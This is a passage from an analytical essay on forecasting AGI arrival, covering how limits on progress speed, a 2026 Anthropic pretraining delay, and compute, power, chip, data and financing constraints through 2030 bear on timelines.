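| 16 doublings | 4.8 years | 9.3 years |
| 34 doublings | 10.2 years | 19.8 years |

With the speed limit fixed at 3.6 months, the earliest date for AGI ranges from 2.4 to 10.2 years away, depending on the distance. Knowing the speed limit exactly would not narrow this range. However carefully an analyst argues for the speed limit, the resulting date is only as reliable as the estimate of the distance.

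A cautious forecaster who wants to *rule out* AGI before some date has to use the shortest distance that could be right, which here gives 2.4 years. A forecaster who can attach probabilities to the distances can say more, because AGI can arrive within *t* years only if the distance is no more than AI can cover in that time:

chance of AGI within *t* years ≤ chance that *D* is at most *r* × *t*

Suppose the three distances are equally likely and the limit of 3.6 months is certain. Then AGI cannot arrive in the first 2.4 years. The chance that it arrives before 4.8 years is at most one third, and the chance that it arrives before 10.2 years is at most two thirds. The real chances may be much lower, since AI progress may never reach the speed limit. If there is a 10% chance that the limit is wrong, each figure rises by up to ten percentage points, so the chance of arrival within the first 2.4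 years could be 10%.

Putting the average distance into the formula instead would give an earliest date that is too late. The average of 8, 16 and 34 is about 19 doublings, which puts the earliest date 5.8 years away. But two of the three equally likely distances are shorter than 19 doublings, so AGI could well arrive sooner.

### When the limit on speed changes

The formula *D*/*r* assumes that the limit stays the same until AGI. If the limit varies, the forecaster has to add up the maximum possible progress for each year and find the first year in which the total reaches *D*.

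Suppose someone proves that the time horizon cannot double in less than 3.6 months during the next two years. It can then double at most 6.7 times in that period. If AGI is 8 doublings away, at least 1.3 will remain after two years, so AGI will not arrive by then. But the proof does not cover the third year, so it does not rule out AI making the remaining progress in the first week of that year. To conclude that AGI will not arrive within 2.4 years, the forecaster has to assume that the limit lasts about five months longer than the proof covers.

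This assumption is modest when AGI is only a few doublings away. If AGI is 34 doublings away, reaching it takes at least 10.2 years at 3.6 months per doubling. The proof covers only the first two years, and the other 8.2 depend on the assumption that the limit stays the same. The next table gives the earliest date for AGI if the limit is 3.6 months per doubling for two years and then changes.

| Remaining distance | Limit falls to 1.8 months | Limit stays at 3.6 months | Limit rises to 7.2 months |
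|---|---|---|---|
| 8 doublings | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 doublings | 3.4 years | 4.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 34 doublings | 6.1 years | 10.2 years | 18.4 years |

There are reasons to expect both slowdowns and speedups. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power slows as projects get bigger, because larger projects take longer to complete. But in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. A forecast made in the spring from the previous year's pace would have missed such a change.

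*Agreements Have a Clock*, a second paper by Gan (2026), includes a model in which an earlier speed is a misleading guide to later speed. The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan assumes takes 18 months at full speed. Progress accelerates as computing power grows and AI speeds up research, so capability reaches the halfway point of the model's scale only after about 15 months. An observer who took the average speed until then as the maximum would conclude that the second half must take at least another 15 months, but in the model it takes three.

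A temporary limit can also make later progress faster. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid progress will follow a temporary restriction on training compute only if AI can catch up with where it would otherwise have been, and either the policy ends suddenly or someone evades it. Both conditions are more likely to hold if companies keep installing chips during the restriction. In Gan's model of a pause by two rival countries, the country that is behind would at first need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited two years and then secretly resumed work, it would need less than six months, because its computing power would have grown.

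Gan's equations can also be used to work out what a pause is worth. In the model, research capacity doubles every year, so the research that a company completes between two dates is proportional to the difference between 2 raised to the later date and 2 raised to the earlier one, with both dates in years. Without a pause, the company works from date 0 to date 1.5. If it does no capability research in the first year and then returns to its usual share of computing power, it finishes at the date *T* for which

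2ᵀ − 2¹ = 2¹·⁵ − 2⁰

The solution is about 1.94 years, or 23 months, so a 12-month pause delays the result by only about five months. Adding the full 12 months to the earliest date would place it about seven months too late.

### Four ways a bound fails to bind

Even a correct upper limit on the speed of progress, combined with a reliable estimate of how much progress remains before AGI, may not change a forecast of when AGI will arrive. This can happen in four ways, each with its own test.

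The limit may lie far above anything the forecaster expected. Suppose we learn that the time horizon cannot double more than once a month over the next year. It could still grow 4,096-fold, while a forecaster who expects a doubling time of 3.6 months expects it to grow about tenfold. To check, the forecaster can add up the probabilities they had given to the outcomes the limit excludes. The forecast will hardly change if the total is 1%, but it will change a lot if the total is 40%.

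The limit may also apply to an input that developers can replace. Suppose a law froze training compute at its present level while algorithmic progress continued at tenfold a year, Ho's best guess. Effective compute would then grow tenfold a year instead of fiftyfold, and a thousandfold increase would take 3 years instead of 1.8. The law would delay the increase by about 14 months, far less than the freeze in training compute alone would suggest.

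The test is to hold the limited input at its maximum, let the other inputs grow as fast as they plausibly could, and calculate the date again. The new date depends on how well the inputs can replace each other. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, developers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods, so limiting computing power also slows the improvement in methods that is meant to replace it. If they are right, the tenfold rate would not last long under the freeze, and the law would constrain progress much more tightly.

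A limit may also apply to an ability that AGI does not need. The 2017 panellist's prediction that robots would go on breaking the dishes is an example. AGI has to do nearly all *cognitive* work, and an AI could do that without ever handling a plate, so the prediction could have remained true for decades without delaying AGI. A limit can delay AGI only if an AI would have to exceed it to count as AGI. That is probably true of a limit on the ability to carry out a month-long project without help, because a great deal of cognitive work consists of such projects.

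Finally, a limit may slow AI down and still leave room for AGI within the period in question. If the time horizon takes at least 3.6 months to double, it can double at most ten times in three years. This is enough if AGI is 8 doublings away but not if it is 16 away, so two people who agree on the limit can reach different conclusions if they disagree about the distance. Someone who believes it is 8 doublings away may still have to move their expected date back by some months, but the limit gives them no reason to rule out AGI within the three years.

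### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 Anthropic took steps to slow its development of AI, and forecasters estimated how much difference they would make. Dario Amodei (2026) described these steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One was to delay the pretraining of Anthropic's next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data.

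*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the pause. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

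If all progress stopped for six weeks, the simple formula would make the earliest date six weeks later. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic delayed only pretraining and continued its other work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the decision does not apply to all of the company's research and development. Researchers can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find. annawang's LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026)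 calls this an algorithmic overhang and gives it as a reason to restrict how companies use a new model internally, instead of stopping them from training the next one.

Anthropic's delay therefore mostly limits an input that others can replace, at least for a few weeks. Growth in computing power further reduces the delay's effect. By the calculation above, even a company that stopped *all* capability research for the first six weeks of Gan's 18-month period would finish only about two weeks late. With most of the research continuing, finishing a few days late is plausible, although the two models differ and neither is precise to the day.

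A shorter restriction can have a larger effect if it applies repeatedly. As an experiment, Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the automation of AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A late start to pretraining happens only once, but the wait would make researchers use an older model each time a better one became available, which would slow work on the next model.

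Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period for new AI systems would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are longer than the wait itself, but Gould and Bostock stress that they are short compared with the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

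Amodei could be right that six weeks is a long time in the race between companies, even if Lifland is right about the 2 to 3 days. Customers comparing products may have to wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next model, but the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends on how far research has advanced and on every company that might get there first. Anthropic's delay does not slow its competitors, so if one of them was going to reach AGI before Anthropic, the earliest date would not change.

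A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would not have held back even Anthropic. Amodei's statement that the company moved pretraining from November to January is evidence against this, but outsiders cannot check the original schedule.

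## Limits on computing power through 2030

Analysts have worked out limits on training compute in more detail than on any other input to AI, because chips and power stations take known amounts of time, money and material to build. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the largest training run a company could carry out by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023.

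Shortages of electric power, chips, training data or time could limit the size of training runs. Time is a constraint because a run has to take many steps one after another. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of these would allow in 2030, assuming that the run would last two to nine months and that one company could get 10 to 40% of the power and chips available for AI.

### Electric power

To find out how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need, Epoch AI started from a run whose details were public. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts (MW) including cooling and other equipment. The run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by then, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long.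 Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts (GW)

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW. All the data centres in the United States drew about 20 GW on average at the time.

A single campus could probably have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A company could spread the run over data centres in several regions to draw on several grids. Epoch AI expected the capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of the total going to AI. If one company had a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get about 8 GW. Because these figures are uncertain, Epoch AI estimated a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

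A determined buyer might get more power than utilities and analysts were forecasting. The United States added 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, and Epoch AI calculated that power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030 even if AI companies had to pay for new plants. Connecting the plants to the grid is the greater difficulty, because transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and new American plants were waiting an average of five years for a connection.

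### Chips

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents.

Production of Nvidia's chips in 2024 was limited by advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, and by the supply of that memory, which manufacturers had nearly sold out until 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, had plenty of capacity for the processors themselves. Nvidia's expected output of H100s for that year would use only about 5% of one of TSMC's advanced production lines. From the planned expansion of packaging and memory production, Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year. A single training run in 2030 could then use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The central estimate was 100 million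 H100-equivalents and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI also calculated an extreme case in which TSMC used all of its most advanced capacity for AI chips from 2024 to 2030. This would allow a training run of 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### Training data

Larger models need more data. Under a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, a developer should use about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With *D* tokens, the model should have *D*/20 parameters, so

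training compute = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, and Epoch AI estimated that images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion. After allowing for poor quality, repeated use of the same data and uncertainty about how many text tokens an image is equivalent to, its estimate was 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. By the formula, this corresponds to 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Compute depends on the square of the data, so a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a 2,600-fold uncertainty about FLOP.

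By the same formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, more than all the text on the web. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, because the evidence for it was still mixed. If it worked well, developers could make as much data as they needed. Epoch AI guessed that generating it might take about as much compute as the training itself.

### Latency and the movement of data

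The fourth limit comes from work that has to happen in sequence. Developers divide the training data into batches. Each batch passes through the model layer by layer, from the first layer to the last and back again, and then the system adjusts the parameters before starting on the next batch. More chips can share the work within a layer, but they cannot start on a layer before finishing the previous one, and every layer takes some minimum time however many chips share it. Therefore

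shortest training time = (*D*/*B*) × *L* × *τ*

where *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers, and *τ* the minimum time per layer for one batch.

The basic operation is the multiplication of two matrices, or tables of numbers. In a server with eight chips, each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from different chips takes at least another 9.2. Each layer needs eight multiplications per batch, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so *τ* is at least 110 microseconds.

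In one example, Epoch AI assumed 120 microseconds per layer, 60 million tokens per batch and a nine-month training run. The largest possible model would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. It would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. A nine-month run allows a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 850 layers.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, making batches larger adds little to what the model learns from each one. A larger model also has more layers. If the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, as Epoch AI assumed, the formula implies that the largest possible run is proportional to

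(training time × *B*/*τ*)^1.5

Halving the time per layer would allow a run 2.8 times larger. But the time per layer is likely to rise, because such a large run needs many servers to work on the same layer, and signals between servers are slower than signals within a server. With 400 microseconds per layer, the largest run falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's final range, which allows for somewhat larger batches, was 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

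Well before a run reaches this limit, its chips may spend much of their time waiting for data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyses how developers divide a run among many chips. We can picture each chip's share of a matrix multiplication as a cube. The arithmetic grows with the cube's volume, while the data the chip must send and receive grows with its surface area. If eight times as many chips share the same work, each cube's sides are half as long. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per operation.

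In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model of a three-month run with 2024 technology, chips start to lose efficiency at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Specialised connections that were already available raise this point to about 10³⁰, and latency makes runs above 10³¹ impossible. By the formula above, a nine-month run could be about five times larger, which is within Epoch AI's range. They expect better connections to add no more than a factor of 100. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches or models with fewer and wider layers, and both may be hard to achieve.

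### Why the total came to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Nine months at most | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

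A training run needs power, chips, data and time, so whichever is scarcest limits its size. A company with enough data for 10³¹ FLOP but enough power for only 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP can use at most 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI thought that power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

The total of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is also where the existing trend was heading. The largest runs by mid-2024 had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate give

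5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹

The trend could therefore continue until 2030 within all four limits. The limits gave no reason to change a forecast of fourfold growth, but they were evidence against much faster growth.

Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is an estimate of what would probably be feasible, not a strict upper bound. It rests on deliberately conservative estimates of supply, so a larger training run would be surprising but not impossible. The extreme case for TSMC comes closer to a true upper bound, and its top figure is a hundred times higher.

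### The argument from lead times

Even if a large enough cluster is possible by 2030, companies may not decide to build it in time. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made this argument in their essay on lead times, or the time between planning a project and using the result. Larger investments require kinds of construction that take longer.

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
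|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to a project's lead time. This would matter less if investors paid for a thousandfold expansion all at once, but Edelman and Ho expect them to proceed in smaller steps because the returns are uncertain. Investors fund one expansion, wait until customers are using the new models, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next. As the projects get larger, the wait before each decision gets longer.

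In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, because the delays add up from one expansion to the next, and would reduce average growth over the ten years to about 1.5-fold a year. Even if total computing power grew this slowly, the company's largest training run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if OpenAI devoted a larger share of its chips to it.

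Edelman and Ho gave several reasons why the added lead time might be small. Investors might not need to wait for revenue if benchmarks became better at predicting a model's economic value. Companies can also build faster than the typical one to two years, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Companies could apply for permits before they have the money, governments could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho thought the added lead time might be as little as four months per tenfold increase, but were confident that it would be positive.

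Events in 2026 have weakened the assumption that investors wait for revenue to grow before funding more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind new computing power for Anthropic. When the company announced the project in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders committed much of the money before that rate rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026, relying on Anthropic's promise of future payments. Still, they are releasing the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

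Spending has not slowed either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on computing power is now growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. But the whole industry cannot expand this fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the surge after ChatGPT. The leading companies have grown faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it. They can continue to do so for some time, since Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

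### Training runs and data centres by late 2026

Later forecasts reached much the same result as the 2024 study. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. It extends the trend in power use to estimate that the run will need about 10 GW, compared with 6 GW in the earlier study. Epoch AI had also stopped expecting training runs to become much longer.

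Run length matters because a longer run spreads the same work over more time. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, divides the growth of compute by the growth of efficiency and of run length:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

The power demand of the largest training runs grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year if, each year, compute grows 4.2-fold, chips become 33 to 52% more efficient and runs become 10 to 20% longer. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, they would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, but this forecast of demand does not model whether anyone can supply that much power, so it sets no upper bound.

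The largest data centres have grown quickly enough to keep up so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW in November, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824 MW. Epoch AI had forecast that a single campus would reach 1 to 5 GW in 2030, so the industry reached the bottom of that range four years early. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a single site would reach 5 GW in about autumn 2028.

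Training runs have also kept to the trend. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Our World in Data reported that December that it had the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of mid-2024 would have produced almost exactly that figure. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would now have to grow about 3.5-fold a year.

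Growth has been much slower in the past year and a half. EPRI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, well ahead of the trend. The record for training compute rose only about 1.7-fold a year from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra. The true record may be higher, because about half of the models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

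A shortage of hardware cannot explain why the record has risen so slowly. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama run, a one-gigawatt site could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra took, and newer chips would do more. Developers have often chosen smaller runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone if it had followed the pattern of earlier versions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was hurrying to compete with Anthropic's coding models and could improve a smaller model sooner by concentrating on the later stages of training.

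*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. A commenter replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the strongest ones may have used more. Even so, models that advanced the state of the art used about a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, so a limit on the size of the largest run would not have constrained them.

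### Electricity, memory and packaging

The limit on *total* computing power constrains companies much more, because training, experiments and paying customers all compete for it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described how Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and its customers ran into usage limits and outages. The limit was binding, because Anthropic could have used more servers immediately.

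The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 attributes the shortage to delays in connecting data centres to the grid and to limited supplies of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Packaging and memory were also the two bottlenecks Epoch AI identified in 2024. Under governments' stated policies, the agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

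AI's share of that increase is about 43 GW of continuous power. A 6 GW training run would take about a seventh of it, so one company could still carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The outlook is much harder to reconcile with the present growth in chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If this stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach almost 2 billion by the end of 2030. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, and every chip in use in 2030 is as efficient as the newest, the chips would still need about 230 GW in total. That is twice the average power the agency expects *all* data centres to draw, including those that do not run AI. Either the growth in chips slows before 2030 or the agency's projection is too low.

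The projection could well be too low, since it is based on stated policies and AI companies have strong reasons to find other sources of power. Epoch AI mentions solar panels with batteries and gas turbines that need no grid connection. It considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, but even that is less than half of what 2 billion chips would need.

### Whether the money will last

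Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information cites his estimate in arguing that capital has become the main bottleneck. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost $300 billion.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). In the first quarter, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American GDP, twice its share before the AI boom. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

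Lenders were still willing to lend in the summer, and in August Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But much of the lending depended on guarantees. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors who lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, and who would be repaid last, demanded 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

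Such guarantees work best if Anthropic gets into trouble alone. A general fall in demand for AI would hurt Broadcom and Google at the very moment when lenders needed them to pay. The Bank of England had a similar worry in November, when it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). By then investors had become more nervous, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*

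I don't think lower share prices have made money the binding limit yet. They do not stop construction of data centres that already have funding, and customers still want more computing power than companies can supply. Because data centres have long lead times, a credit squeeze that began now would mostly reduce capacity opening in 2028 and later. Financing would then limit computing power more than electricity or chips would, since a company that cannot borrow to build a data centre cannot use a grid connection.

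### How long the largest run can outgrow the supply

The largest training run can grow faster than the world's computing capacity only while it uses a small share of that capacity. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was running, according to Epoch AI. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. If those rates continued, the share would roughly double every year, reaching 20% in 2028 and 40% in 2029. One company could obtain at most 40%, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. After that, the largest run could grow only about as fast as the total supply, unless chips or training methods made better use of the hardware. If companies continue to choose smaller runs, as they have since early 2025, they will reach this limit later.

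Training models for longer can do little to overcome the limits on computing power, because a developer whose run takes too long risks finishing after a competitor who started later with better chips and methods. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that this growth may slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Data and latency are less pressing limits. The text of the web alone could support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which fourfold annual growth from GPT-6 Astra would reach in late 2029. Developers have also begun to need less human writing. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its reasoning model R1. Data would become a serious limit again if this worked only in fields such as mathematics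 and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The latency limit is at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 3,000 times the size of the largest known run, and fourfold annual growth would not reach it until 2032.

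## How slower growth in computing power would slow AI capability

Limits on chips and electricity affect when AGI arrives only if slower growth in computing power also slows growth in AI capability. Whitfill and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to estimate how large that slowdown would be. Their model links METR's time horizon to the computing power a company uses for research and development (R&D), which includes final training runs and experiments but not serving customers.

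### The two equations

The first equation makes the time horizon *Y* depend on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*C* is training compute, *A* is the gain from better methods, and *F* is some rule that turns effective compute into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how methods improve. It adapts a standard economic model of research by Charles Jones:

improvement in *A* per year = *k* × *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

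*E* is the computing power used for experiments and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much more a company discovers by running more experiments, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a constant *E* adds the same amount to *A* every year, so *A* grows by a smaller percentage each year.

### Why the two growth rates are proportional

Growth rate here means how fast a quantity's logarithm rises. A quantity that quadruples each year has twice the growth rate of one that doubles, because it doubles twice in the same time.

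Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of methods, which is *k* × *E*^λ/*A*^β. If *A*^β grows faster than *E*^λ, this fraction falls and progress slows. If *A*^β grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent rates of growth this adjustment takes only months.

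From 2019 to 2025, computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. In the model, this can happen only if *F* is a power law, meaning that *Y* is proportional to (*A* × *C*)^γ for some fixed γ. The growth rate of *Y* is then γ times the combined growth rates of *A* and *C*. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total, so

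growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. With these figures, doubling R&D compute eventually multiplies the time horizon by 1.85. The larger training run contributes a factor of 1.37, and the better methods found through the extra experiments contribute a factor of 1.35.

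In the data for OpenAI, computing power and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. The next table starts from that rate. Five doublings would raise the time horizon from 5 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, to a working month.

| Growth in R&D compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 2.9 years |
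| 1.8-fold a year (half the growth rate) | 14 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.3-fold a year (a quarter) | 28 months | 11.7 years |

Edelman and Ho expected a milder slowdown from longer lead times. They thought OpenAI's computing power, measured in dollars, might grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, total growth falls from 3.1-fold to 2.1-fold a year. That cuts the growth rate by a third and lengthens a 7-month doubling time to between 10 and 11 months.

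If computing power stopped growing, the formula would give zero long-run growth in the time horizon, but methods would keep improving for years at a falling rate. If β is 1 and methods are improving 3.5-fold a year when experimental computing power freezes, they would be 2.25 times as efficient after one year and 3.5 times after two, compared with 3.5 and 12 times on the old trend.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

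If *F* is a power law, models that use the same methods but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the line should have the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families that come in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated time horizons from benchmark scores.

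This gave them 30 data points. They fitted a single slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same data, so the data per parameter fell as the models grew. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same accuracy in predicting text. This raised the R² to 0.949. The fitted slope is the 0.454 given above, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer.

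The test supports the first equation across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though for only two families of models. It cannot test the second equation, because all the models in a family use the same methods. The main evidence that experiments drive better methods is that computing power and the time horizon rose together, but staff and budgets also grew exponentially in those years.

The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. For the time horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year, effective compute has to grow about 14-fold. Whitfill and colleagues divided out the growth in training compute and estimated that better methods contribute about 3.5-fold a year. This estimate is close to the three compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which range from about threefold to fourfold, but its confidence interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

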